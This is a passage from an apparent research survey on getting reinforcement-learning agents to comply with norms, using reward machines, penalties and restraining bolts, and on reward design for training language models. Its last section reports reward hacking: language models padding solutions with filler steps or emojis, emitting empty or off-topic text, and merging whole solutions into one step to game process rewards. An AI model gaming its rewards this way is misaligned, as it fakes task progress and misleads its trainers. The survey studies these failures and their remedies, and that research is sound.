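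This is consistent with the negative result for "infinitely often b". Alur and colleagues considered a single machine that reads only labels and must work in every environment. Le and colleagues build a new machine for each set of states and actions, and it reads the actual transitions. In the loop where b occurs once every hundred steps, their machine can detect the loop and give 1 at every step, including the 99 without b. The impossibility result for discounted rewards also still holds, because the machine Le and colleagues build relies on averages.

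### What average reward costs

The general machine can be enormous because it needs a state for every set of transitions it might have recorded. The robot on six cells has up to 21 product states and five actions, so even if every action had only one possible outcome, there would be up to 105 transitions and 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) sets of them. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only one more state than the rule's automaton, or four states for the robot.

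Standard methods for learning from average reward usually assume that the agent can reach every state from every other. The product of the environment and a reward machine often breaks this assumption. After a second visit to the petrol station, for example, the car can never return to the machine state for "visited once".

Le and colleagues therefore solve a series of discounted problems with increasing accuracy, using γ = 1 − 1/k in round k. They prove that, with probability 1, every policy the method produces from some round onwards is optimal, but nobody can tell when that round has been reached. In the example with the quick and slow options, the discounted optimum switches to the slow option after about 900 rounds if q = 0.01, and after about 9,000 if q = 0.001. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* objects that these discount factors have no connection to the structure of the environment,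 so the proof gives no insight into when the optimum emerges.

No other method can completely remove this uncertainty. Alur and colleagues proved that for rules of the form "always safe", the amount of experience needed can't be calculated from just the number of states and actions and the desired accuracy. Suppose one room is perfectly safe and another has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident at each step. An agent that stays in the second room forever is certain to have an accident, but a learner that spends 100,000 steps there has a 90% chance of seeing none. With discounting at γ = 0.99, a penalty of p for the accident reduces the expected return by only about 0.0001p, so a learner that misses the danger is still close to optimal. This insensitivity makes guarantees possible for discounted learning, but it also means that the discounted return doesn't accurately represent a rule that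 requires safety forever.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method that gives up some generality for easier learning. It considers environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, and rules that a satisfying run would still satisfy whatever had happened before it. "Infinitely often b" qualifies, but "always safe" does not. In such environments, the best possible probability of satisfying the rule is either 0 or 1, so the dead ends in the counterexample can't arise.

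Their reward machine follows the rule's automaton and gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. These transitions must recur forever for the rule to hold. The agent can also reset the automaton to its starting state for a penalty, which keeps every product state within reach and lets the agent learn in one continuous run. If the penalty is too small, the agent could repeatedly collect rewards on a path that violates the rule and then reset. The penalty used in their proof depends on the environment, so here too the designer can't be certain of choosing the right setting in advance. For example, if some policy resets only once in a thousand steps, the penalty has to be at least 1,000.

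Kazemi and colleagues compared the new method with two earlier ones based on discounting, trying 200 combinations of settings for each method and task. In a continuous run of 10 million steps, the earlier methods failed on many tasks with all 200 combinations, while on every task the new method satisfied the rule with probability 1 with some combinations. When the earlier methods could restart in a good state, neither approach was consistently faster. On one small grid, the new method took 0.99 seconds and the earlier ones took 20.23 and 9.88. On a larger grid, the new method took 16.43 seconds and the earlier ones took 3.45 and 3.09.

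### Fulfilling a duty ever more rarely

These translations preserve the rule's meaning, including its lack of a deadline. "Eventually help the injured person" is satisfied even if the agent helps after a million steps. This becomes a problem once the agent also has a task.

In an example from Kazemi and colleagues, an agent earns 1 per step for staying in one state, but a rule requires it to visit another state infinitely often. If it stays for k rewarded steps between visits, its average reward is k/(k + 2). That is 0.8 for k = 8 and 0.998 for k = 998, and both schedules satisfy the rule. For any fixed schedule, one with longer gaps between visits earns more. An agent with unlimited memory can make each gap longer than the last, which satisfies the rule and earns the maximum average of 1. If the designer ranks the rule above the task, the optimal policy makes the required visits less and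 less often.

Their remedy accepts slightly less than the maximum average reward. At each step, there is a small probability β that the machine switches from the ordinary reward to a lower one until the agent makes progress on the rule. For any tolerance, a small enough β and a large enough reset penalty produce a finite-memory policy that satisfies the rule and comes within that tolerance of the best average. But choosing β then also means deciding how often the agent should fulfil its duty, and a designer who cares about that frequency should state it in the rule.

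### Reward machines with clocks

An ordinary reward machine can enforce a deadline of 14 steps only by using separate states to count them. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks instead. In a timed reward machine, a transition can require a clock to be within certain limits and can reset it. The machine can also penalize the agent for each unit of time it spends in a state, so a designer can make a penalty grow with lateness. The agent chooses how long to wait as well as what to do next. Rewards are discounted by γ according to elapsed time, so a penalty at a distant deadline is as weak as before.

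In the running example, a taxi has to pick up a passenger within 14 time units and drive slowly because of heavy traffic. If the clocks take only whole-number values, the product has finitely many states, so an optimal policy exists and Q-learning converges to it.

If time is continuous, there may be no optimal policy. In another example, an agent that waits for more than zero but less than one unit of time earns 5, minus a small penalty for waiting, and then 7 for its next step. At γ = 0.9, its return approaches 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 11.3 as the wait gets shorter. If it doesn't wait, it loses 10 instead of earning 5, and its return falls to −3.7. Every positive wait is worse than some shorter one, so none is optimal. Similarly, a guest who must return an umbrella strictly before noon, and values every extra moment with it, has no best time to return it.

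Roy and colleagues therefore look for nearly optimal policies and consider only waiting times close to the whole numbers where the limits lie. The product is still much larger than with whole-number clocks. In one taxi task, 500 environment states and a five-state machine gave 127,500 product states with whole-number clocks and about 23.4 million with continuous time. The learner visited only 910 states in the first case and 2,990 in the second.

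Roy and colleagues also compared two rewards for a taxi that had to wait at least 12 time units before the pickup, then complete two further stages within 15 units each. The agent did not reliably learn the task when it received a reward of 1 only for completing everything on time, but it did when it also received a reward for each stage. They say that the extra rewards leave the specification unchanged. However, they don't show that these rewards are potential-based, so the optimal policy could still differ from the one most likely to meet every deadline.

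### Fixing a horizon

Most designers avoid endless runs by ending each run after T steps. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) translates rules on finite traces into a reward, given at the end of the run if the automaton tracking the rule is in an accepting state. Without discounting, the expected reward is the probability of satisfying the rule, so a policy that maximises expected reward also maximises that probability.

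Discounting does no harm here if every run has the same length, because it multiplies every policy's return by the same amount. If runs can end early, it favours fast policies over reliable ones. At γ = 0.98, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time and ends at step 5 returns 0.72, while one that always succeeds but ends at step 20 returns 0.67.

A designer who fixes a horizon of T steps gives up everything the rule requires after step T. In the example with the quick and slow options, when q = 0.01, the slow option has only a 63% chance of reaching b within 100 steps, so an agent with that limit takes the quick one. The slow option becomes better once the limit reaches 231 steps. Discounting has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off, since later events still count, but by an amount that soon becomes negligible.

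A duty can also go unenforced because the run ends before its deadline. If the run ends after 15 steps and checkout is at step 20, the guest can sell the umbrella without facing the penalty, and the run still counts as compliant. If every duty is due a fixed number of steps after its trigger, the designer can prevent this by stopping new triggers at step T and letting the run continue until the last deadline has passed.

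## Charging for violations instead of paying for compliance

Rewarding every compliant step is equivalent to giving a constant reward at each step and subtracting a penalty for violations. The constant reward makes an agent stall. A normative restraining bolt keeps only the penalty, so an agent gains nothing by waiting while no rule applies, or by creating a situation in which it can comply. The designer still has to choose the size of each penalty. An agent may also end its run to avoid further penalties, or break a rule when the violation gains it more reward than the penalty takes away.

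### Formulas for violations

The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 reduced the logic of obligation to the logic of necessity. On his account, "α is obligatory" means that if α fails, a sanction necessarily follows. Neufeld and colleagues negate the formula for compliance to get a formula for violation, and attach a negative reward to it as the sanction.

| Norm | Violation formula | Automaton's state after the penalty |
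|---|---|---|
| Punctual | eventually (β and ¬α) | Starting state |
| Achievement | eventually (β and (¬α until d)) | Starting state |
| Maintenance | eventually (β and (¬d until ¬α)) | The state just before the violation |

The last column is needed because an "eventually" formula, once true, stays true for the rest of the trace. Without a reset, the agent would be penalized again at every later step. A merchant penalized 5 for entering a dangerous area would lose up to 50 in total at γ = 0.9, and would have no reason to avoid a second one because the penalty would be the same either way.

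The state the automaton resets to after a violation determines how often the agent is penalized. A surgeon who takes off the mask during an operation is penalized at every step until it is back on, because the automaton returns to the state in which the duty is in force. But if the surgeon has no mask on at the first cut, the automaton is still in its starting state when the violation occurs, and it returns there. If the trigger is true only at the first cut, the surgeon is not penalized for going without a mask for the rest of the operation. The designer can prevent this by defining the trigger as "an operation is under way", which stays true throughout.

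A missed deadline also returns the automaton to its start state, so a library borrower with an overdue book pays one fine and then owes nothing more. To still require the book's return, the designer has to add a contrary-to-duty norm with its own fine.

Contrary-to-duty norms only work because each norm has a separate penalty. If a single formula required both "do not hurt her feelings" and "if you have hurt them, make amends", hurting her feelings once would make the formula permanently false, even if the agent then made amends.

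### Three sets of norms for the merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a larger map of the merchant's world, choosing the penalties by trial and error. Without norms, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits on the way. The researchers then trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms.

| Set of norms | Rule | Reward | What the merchant learned |
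|---|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | Keep out of dangerous areas | −5 | It entered only the area it could not avoid |
| Pacifist | Unload if attacked there | −120 | It unloaded |
| Environmentally friendly | Do not extract wood | −100 | It extracted wood only once |
| Environmentally friendly | Exception: extracting is allowed when carrying no wood | +100 | It used the exception for that one extraction |
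| Early | Reach the market before sunset | −50 | It took a shorter, less profitable route |

The merchant behaved as intended in all three cases, which shows that fines can handle exceptions, deadlines and amends. But each case is a single demonstration on a small map, so they provide little evidence of how reliably the method works.

### The bonus for a permitted exception

The +100 is the only positive reward in these cases. It does no harm there because every extraction without wood in the inventory also breaks the general ban, so the merchant always receives +100 and −100 on the same step. If a step ever gave the +100 without the −100, the merchant could collect it as a bonus.

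This can happen in several ways:

- **Overlapping exceptions.** If the designer adds a second exception for extracting at night, a merchant without wood that extracts at night receives −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.
- **Different timing.** If the fine falls due five steps after the bonus, the pair is worth 100 − 59 = 41 at γ = 0.9.
- **A change in the rules.** If the designer suspends the ban and forgets the exception, every extraction by a merchant without wood earns 100.
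- **A faulty sensor.** If the detector for the ban misses an extraction that the detector for the exception registers, the merchant keeps the bonus.

It is safer to write the exception into the violation formula, as "eventually (at a tree, extracting, and already carrying wood)", with a reward of −100. The totals are the same as before, and no positive reward is left to exploit. However, the designer has to rewrite the formula whenever an exception changes, whereas a separate exception can be switched on and off. Neither version stops an agent from causing the exception, as Alcaraz's tram did by falling behind schedule.

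### The smallest sufficient penalty

With a penalty p for each violation, a policy's compliance reward is B(π) = −p × N(π), where N(π) is the expected discounted number of violations. The criterion for the intended policy π* then becomes

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ p × [N(π) − N(π*)] for every policy π.

Suppose π* is the ethical-optimal policy, so no policy has a lower N, and no policy with the same N has a higher J. Policies that tie with π* on violations satisfy the inequality at any p. Every other policy sets a lower limit on p, and the smallest sufficient penalty is the highest of these limits:

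p = max [J(π) − J(π*)] / [N(π) − N(π*)], over all π with N(π) > N(π*).

This threshold is the largest ratio of task return gained to violations added. At this value, π* ties with a violating policy, and above it only ethical-optimal policies are optimal.

For the robot on six cells, the ratio is 2.439/0.9, which again gives a threshold of 2.71. For the merchant who takes the wood, it is 67.67/0.656, or 103.14, the same lower limit as for the bonus at every compliant step. Unlike that bonus, the penalty has no upper limit here, so any penalty above 103.14 works.

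Because the formula uses a ratio, the violation with the largest gain may not determine the penalty. Without discounting, a shortcut that gains 50 and always breaks the rule requires a penalty of 50, while one that gains only 1 but breaks the rule once in a thousand runs requires a penalty of 1,000.

The designer can find the maximum without listing all the policies. Once she knows J and N for the intended policy, she can start with no penalty, find the optimal policy, compute its ratio, raise the penalty to that value and repeat. The penalty rises each round but never exceeds the maximum, because each new value is the ratio of some policy. In the public civility game, with the ethical rewards in place of violations, the weight goes from 0 to 0.33 to 0.7, where it stops.

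### One objective for each norm

With several norms, the designer must set a penalty for each, and raising one penalty can make the agent violate another norm. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective. The agent estimates future task reward and, separately for each norm, future violations. It weights each violation estimate by that norm's penalty, combines these with the reward estimate, and chooses the action with the best total.

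They call a policy maximally compliant if, from every state, no other policy does better on any of the norms. Their Theorem 1 states that such a policy minimizes the discounted number of violations of each norm, which follows almost directly from the definition, since each violation counts as −1. Because of the discounting, a maximally compliant agent may put off a violation even if it then commits more of them. At γ = 0.9, for example, two violations seven steps from now together count as 0.96, less than one violation now.

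A maximally compliant policy doesn't always exist, because one norm may require what another forbids. Condition 1 rules out such conflicts by requiring every state to have at least one action that is optimal for all the norms at once. A maximally compliant policy then exists (Theorem 2), because the agent can choose such an action in each state.

When norms do conflict, the designer ranks them in an ordered normative restraining bolt. The agent should first minimize violations of the highest-ranked norm, then, among the policies that tie, minimize violations of the next, and so on. Such a policy always exists, and the paper proves that with suitable penalties, every optimal policy minimizes violations in this order.

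Neufeld and colleagues find these penalties with convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, while this version stores a list of vectors, each with one entry per norm and one for the task. It keeps every vector that would be best under some choice of penalties, and the policies behind these vectors form the convex hull. They then use linear programming to find the penalties with the smallest total that make the desired policy beat every other policy in the hull by a small margin. With a single norm, the result is the ratio formula plus that margin.

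The computed penalties for the pacifist merchant were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for not unloading. Neufeld and colleagues had earlier chosen values of 5 and 120 by hand, which were about 75% higher.

In another case, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset, and the only way there led through a dangerous area. The designer ranked punctuality above avoiding danger, but the computed penalty was 15.5 for being late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. Those penalties alone would have kept the merchant at home, so the rewards for gathering and selling goods must have made up the difference. The smallest penalty for a norm therefore depends on how much the task already encourages compliance, so it doesn't measure how important the norm is.

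With only the ban on dangerous areas in force, the merchant circled near its home until the episode timed out. Penalizing violations does not reward an agent for stalling, but stalling can still be optimal when all progress requires a violation.

Separate estimates also let the designer suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero. In a test, the ban on extracting wood had an exception that began after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second and then obeyed the ban again. Suspending a norm this way avoids retraining but doesn't guarantee an optimal policy under the new rules. The estimates describe what happens if the agent keeps behaving as it did under the old rules, so a merchant may not take a detour towards newly available trees.

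The main obstacle is the size of the convex hull, which in the worst case contains every deterministic policy. Even the robot on six cells may have nearly 480 trillion such policies. Computing the two penalties for the sunset case took about two and a half hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory.

### The car that never leaves the garage

Very large penalties can make the calculation unnecessary if the agent can be sure of complying. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves for a class of control problems that any large enough penalty makes every optimal controller safe, and as good at its task as safety allows. The proof shows that such a penalty makes states from which the system can't remain safe less attractive than states from which it can.

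Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that can either take its user to a destination or stay in the garage. If avoiding collisions has strict priority, the car never leaves, because any trip carries some risk and staying in the garage carries none. A large enough penalty for collisions has the same effect.

Suppose the car has three policies, with these figures per trip:

| Policy | Task return | Expected collisions |
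|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garage | 0 | 0 |
| Drive carefully | 40 | 0.001 |
| Drive fast | 50 | 0.011 |

Careful driving is better than fast driving if the penalty is above 10/0.01 = 1,000, and better than staying in the garage if the penalty is below 40/0.001 = 40,000. A penalty therefore has an upper limit if the intended policy sometimes breaks the rule.

Sometimes no penalty per violation makes the policy a designer wants optimal. Suppose one policy returns 10 with two violations, another returns 4 with one, and a third returns 0 with none. If p is the penalty for each violation, the middle policy beats the first only when p is above 6 and the third only when p is below 4. Singh and colleagues note that weighted sums can only find policies on the convex hull, and the middle policy lies inside it. Choosing between the other two policies by coin toss gives the same average number of violations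 and a higher average return of 5. But a designer who wants no run to have more than one violation would still prefer the middle policy.

Large penalties can also hinder learning. In NormGym, where each violation carried a penalty of 20, the penalties made agents much worse at reaching their goals and barely improved their compliance. Li and colleagues report that adding penalties raised the share of café episodes that reached both goals without a violation from 6.7% to 8.0% with one network and from 8.7% to 12.7% with the other. In layouts the agents hadn't seen, the penalties did not improve compliant success.

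The two goals together were worth 20 points, which a single violation cancelled, while each step of waiting subtracted only 0.1. An agent that breaks the rule about once per attempt therefore does about as well by waiting, but waiting gives it little practice at complying.

### Pac-Man under conflicting norms

Neufeld and colleagues could not use convex hull value iteration for Pac-Man, so in their 2026 study they searched for penalties by training and testing agents. The maze had 55 food pellets worth 10 points each, two ghosts and two power pellets. Eating a power pellet temporarily let Pac-Man eat ghosts, worth 200 points each. Winning added 500 points, losing subtracted 500, and each step subtracted 1.

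One norm, "vegan", forbade eating ghosts. Another, "hungry", required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. A third required it to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. Each agent learned with one of two neural-network methods: DQN, which estimates the value of each action, or PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. The networks received 83 features of the game and the states of the norms' automata.

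For each set of norms, Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. They scored each combination by adding the agent's share of the maximum game score to its compliance with each norm, which they weighted by 10 for a lower-ranked norm and 100 for a higher-ranked one. With these weights, a large improvement in compliance with the lower norm could outweigh a slight decline in compliance with the higher one. When they tried weights closer to strict priority for the higher norm, compliance with that norm improved only marginally, and the agent violated the lower norm much more often.

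Each row of the final results is an average over 20 separately trained agents, each tested on 10,000 games. The hungry norm can be broken at most once per game, and the vegan norm up to four times.

| Norms | Method | Hungry violations per game | Vegan violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
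| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan and stop | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan and stop | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

Under the vegan norm, DQN's violations fell from 3.71 to 0.009 per game and its score fell from 1,490 to 869. The uneaten ghosts were worth about 740 points, but the score fell by only 621, partly because the agent won more of its games. The penalty, chosen by a search, was 1,637, roughly eight times the value of a ghost. As the penalty rose, both violations and score fell and then levelled off, as the theory predicts for a large enough penalty.

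These results were better than those of two earlier methods, which correct an agent's choices by logical planning and had 0.06 and 0.19 vegan violations per game. The comparison isn't quite even, because the bolt had more training experience, while the planning methods needed a model of the environment and of the norms. With screen images as input, the bolt also worked for the vegan norm alone, but training failed when the vegan and hungry norms conflicted.

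When both norms applied, hungry had the higher priority, so the best Pac-Man could do was eat exactly one ghost. PPO came close, with 1.03 ghosts per game and few hungry violations. DQN won only 18% of its games. Both methods trained with the same penalties, which the search had chosen using PPO, so they had the same optimal policies. DQN's failure was therefore a failure to learn, and is not evidence that the penalties misrepresented what the designer wanted.

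An agent can also avoid the penalty without complying if its score never reaches 100, the deadline for eating a ghost. DQN broke the hungry norm in 41% of games, so in the other 59% it either ate a ghost in time or never reached 100. It ate a ghost in at most 9% of games, so its score stayed below 100 in at least half of all games. The study doesn't show whether DQN had learned to stay below 100 to avoid the penalty or was just playing badly.

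### Ending the run to stop the fines

Rewarding an agent for each step it complies gives it a reason to prolong a run, while expected penalties for violations give it a reason to end the run early. Suppose a robot is 20 steps from delivering a parcel worth 10, has a 5% chance of hitting someone at each step, and loses 12 for each collision. Without discounting, it expects to lose 12 and earn 10 if it continues, so it does better by ending the run at once. That may be acceptable if it can switch itself off harmlessly, but not if the quickest way to end the run is to drive down the stairs.

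*ROSARL* (2023) studies this problem for environments in which a run ends when the agent enters an unsafe state. If the penalty for entering that state is too small, the agent enters it on purpose to avoid losing more reward elsewhere. Suppose an agent loses 1 point of reward per step and has a 10% chance at each step of reaching a safe exit. It expects to lose 10 points before it gets out, so the penalty for entering the unsafe state must exceed 10. With a 1% chance, the penalty must exceed 100. *ROSARL* derives a sufficient penalty from the size of the environment and a measure of how well the agent can control where it ends up. This measure is 1 when nothing depends on chance and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance.

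Another remedy is to keep charging the agent after the violation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and loses C at every step forever. Suppose the ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. At best, the agent earns r_max for H steps and then loses C per step, while a safe action earns at least r_min per step forever. The safe action is therefore better if

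C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H is 10 and 1.73 if H is 100. The designer needs only the range of rewards and the horizon, not the ratio for every policy.

This remedy conflicts with the resets in a normative restraining bolt. An agent that keeps receiving the same penalty forever after its first violation has no reason to avoid a second one or to make amends. Permanent penalties suit violations that cannot be put right. For other violations, the designer can reset the automaton and add a final penalty to account for any penalties the agent would escape by leaving early.

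### Whether a fine can express a norm

A penalty that is large enough in one environment may be too small in another. The robot on six cells answers a call if the penalty is 3 and the parcel is worth 10. If the parcel is worth 20 and the penalty is still 3, the robot drives past the call, because the smallest sufficient penalty has doubled to 5.42.

Some philosophers and computer scientists see this as a limitation of reward itself. In *Norms at a Price*, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue that a trained policy records only how strongly each consideration counts, not which considerations rule out others. In a later paper, *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) conclude that a reward can convey a norm only as a price, which a large enough gain will exceed even if every violation is noticed.

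Baum and colleagues give the example of an email agent that negotiates a deal and must keep its client's messages confidential. In their view, the norm means that closing the deal is no reason to disclose anything, however much the deal is worth, rather than that disclosure carries a large penalty. Disclosure might still be right if a message revealed a threat to somebody's safety. They accept that a penalty is good enough for some norms, such as speed limits.

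The ratio formula limits the scope of this argument. In a known environment with finitely many states and actions, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy ethical-optimal, so no available gain can outweigh it. The argument still applies when the agent may later meet gains that the designer did not foresee. An infinite penalty does not solve the problem, because every policy with any chance of a violation would have the same return of minus infinity, and the agent could no longer tell careful driving from fast driving.

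One reply is to rank the objectives instead of adding them up. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty then does not matter. A robot that ranks the rule above the task answers the call no matter how much the parcel is worth.

Baum and colleagues concede that a strict ranking stops lower-ranked considerations from outweighing higher-ranked ones. But they object that it fixes the same priorities in advance for every context, and that practical methods optimize the higher-ranked objective only within a tolerance.

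The first objection seems weaker than the second. A ranking that puts preventing serious harm above confidentiality, and confidentiality above the deal, gives the right answer in their own example, and conditional norms can cover many others. The tolerance is harder to avoid. Under a strict ranking, the task reward only breaks ties between actions with equal expected violations. Ties are possible in a small table of estimates like Neufeld's, but a neural network's estimates almost never agree exactly, so without a tolerance the task reward would hardly count, and the car would stay in the garage. With a tolerance, the agent can again trade small risks of violation for task reward.

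Another reply, which Baum and colleagues favour for norms that no gain should outweigh, is to remove the forbidden action. If the robot can't enter the office while it owes help, its best policy is to help first, whatever the parcel is worth and even without a penalty. But the designer has to know in advance which action would break the rule, and blocking that action achieves little if a faulty motor can carry the robot into the office anyway.

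Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent learn such restrictions from demonstrations in a simulated supermarket. If the demonstrators always took the same action in a state, the agent treated it as obligatory. If they took different actions, it treated each as permitted. It treated any action they never took in that state as forbidden. This left the agent with a single action in 278 of the 349 positions on the way to the shopping baskets. It reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of training, without violating a norm. An ordinary Q-learning agent penalized 50 per violation needed about 1,500 episodes to become reliable and broke norms along the way.

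But the demonstrations came from that same Q-learning agent after its training. The restrictions were therefore based on what the agent had learned from the fines, and the comparison of learning speeds leaves out that earlier training. The method also assumes that every action has its expected result. If one doesn't, the agent can end up in a state no demonstrator visited, where it has no permitted action.

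Restrictions work poorly if the agent has not learned to plan around them. In Neufeld's small Pac-Man game, a filter that blocked forbidden actions stopped an ordinary Q-learning agent from eating any ghosts, but the agent's win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and its average score from 442 to 25. The same filter raised the win rate of agents that had trained with penalties. Neufeld compares the first agent to a car that learns a road is private only at the entrance and has to turn back, when it could have taken another route from the beginning.

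## Compliance payments in the training of language models

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, and reward them partly for following rules such as "every step must be correct" or "if you broke an instruction, say so". Models trained this way have padded their answers with needless steps to collect more reward, much as the merchant kept failing to escape. But the grader is often another network that makes mistakes, and training rarely reaches an optimal policy, so bad behaviour doesn't prove that the reward made it optimal.

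### Text as a decision process

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the training of language models as an MDP in which the state is the partial solution so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a whole reasoning step as one action. The text so far shows what the model has already done, so the state needs no separate automaton to record it. An episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit, so the model largely controls how long its episodes are.

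Either the user's request or the model's own answer can trigger a rule. For example, the user might demand a certain format, or the model might break an instruction. The model can't change the request, so it can cause only the second kind of trigger.

The reward may come from a program that checks the final answer or the format, or from a second language model that grades the text against a rubric, or list of criteria. To reward individual steps, developers train a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct. Training usually also penalizes text that the original model would have been unlikely to write. This discourages strange output but doesn't rule it out.

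### Padding a solution

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report an early and clear case of padding. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and each reasoning step earned up to 1 more, based on its score from a process reward model.

The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, then steps of a single word or an emoji. The single-word and emoji steps shown scored between 0.12 and 0.20, but the whole response had a return of 146.42.

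The process reward model gave the filler low scores, but any positive score adds to the total. At 0.12 each, 42 filler steps earn more than a correct answer. A perfect grader would give the emoji zero, but it would still have to reward unnecessary steps that are true. The problem, as with the bonus for every compliant step, is that each step adds its own reward.

Gao and colleagues also inserted meaningless or repeated steps into a correct solution, and the padded versions received far higher returns than the original. This test involves no training, so it shows that the reward itself favours padding.

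They proposed two remedies, Clipping and Delta. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, which turns the bonus into a penalty. Steps that score above the threshold get nothing, and steps below it lose reward. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last gets only the reward for a correct answer. When the rewards are added up, all the scores cancel except the first step's.

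Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9 each, and a padded version adds 20 filler steps that score 0.2 each. With a clipping threshold of 0.8, the totals for the steps are:

| Reward for steps | Four steps | With 20 filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scores | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Clipping | 0 | −12 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Potential-based, with Φ zero at the start and end | 0 | 0 |

Delta is close to potential-based shaping with γ = 1 and a potential of minus the step score, but the first step's score does not cancel out. This gives the model an incentive to open with a safe step.

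Delta also gives each difference one step too early. Proper shaping would give the difference between the scores of steps 2 and 3 when the model writes step 3. Delta gives it for step 2, so the reward for step 2 depends on what the model writes next. Training credits a step only with rewards from that step onwards. Step 3 therefore gets credit for its own score, while the deduction of that score falls on step 2. Gao and colleagues prove that every step except the last receives credit for its own score plus the reward for the final answer, so Delta limits the step reward but doesn't cancel it.

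Since the last step gets no credit for its score, the model still has some incentive to delay finishing. Clipping the scores first removes this incentive, because a clipped score is never above zero.

The table shows the accuracy on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, when the model always chose the most likely next token.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% |
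| Correct answers | 30.58% |
| Correct answers and plain step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% |
| Correct answers and clipped scores | 30.30% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers and both remedies | 31.44% |

The remedies prevented the damage but brought little further improvement. With both remedies, five of the six models were 0.2 to 0.9 points more accurate than with the reward for correct answers alone, and the sixth was 0.4 points less accurate.

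### Too many steps or too few

Cheng and colleagues blame the practice of adding up step scores. Their process reward model could give negative scores as well as positive ones. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum as its reward, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. In their analysis, rewarding the sum trains a model to write preliminary thoughts, which score well, and to leave out the solution, where it might make mistakes.

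Replacing the sum with the lowest score of any step removed the incentive to pad, because an extra step can't raise a minimum. Average accuracy rose to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding only correct final answers. But after about 270 training steps, the model began to write things like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all.

A response without mathematics contains no mathematical mistake, so giving one resembles vacuous compliance. Cheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the process reward model, which processes the response from left to right without information about whether more text will follow. A grader given the whole response could reject it, but only if the grading criteria required a solution as well as correct steps. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%.

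In another variant, the model put its whole response into one very long step. The cause was not the step scores but the training method's baseline, a typical reward that training subtracts to reduce noise. Cheng and colleagues had subtracted the average reward per step once for every step, so responses with more steps lost more. A baseline is harmless only if the model's choice of action can't affect it.

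Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, produced both extremes with the same base model. One of their rewards gave 60% weight to a verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the share of steps judged correct. Under this reward, the number of steps in solutions grew during training. One problem took 19 steps early on and 39 later, with simple additions split into several parts. This reward led to the lowest accuracy of the four they compared.

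The share of correct steps can't grow without limit, but extra correct steps can still raise it by diluting a mistake, even with a perfect grader. One wrong step in 19 leaves 94.7% correct, while one in 39 leaves 97.4%, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. But the training method compares 16 solutions to the same problem and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If all 16 get the same verdict, a difference of 0.011 can matter as much as a large one.

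Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps. If a solution has ten correct steps, each earns 0.1, and the last step gets credit for only that 0.1. If it has one correct step, the whole text gets credit for 1. Without a further penalty, the model wrote its entire solution as one step.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula with a similar bias. The reward for each step is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the step is correct. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so if each step has a probability of 0.9, the total reward is −1.05 for ten steps and −0.21 for two. Unless the designer adds something else to the reward, the best plan is to write as few steps as possible.

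Padding also appeared when the task was to judge another text. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for covering the points that human critics had made produced too many critiques. Under later versions of the reward, it eventually repeated the same critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The remedy was to make the grader check for repetition first.

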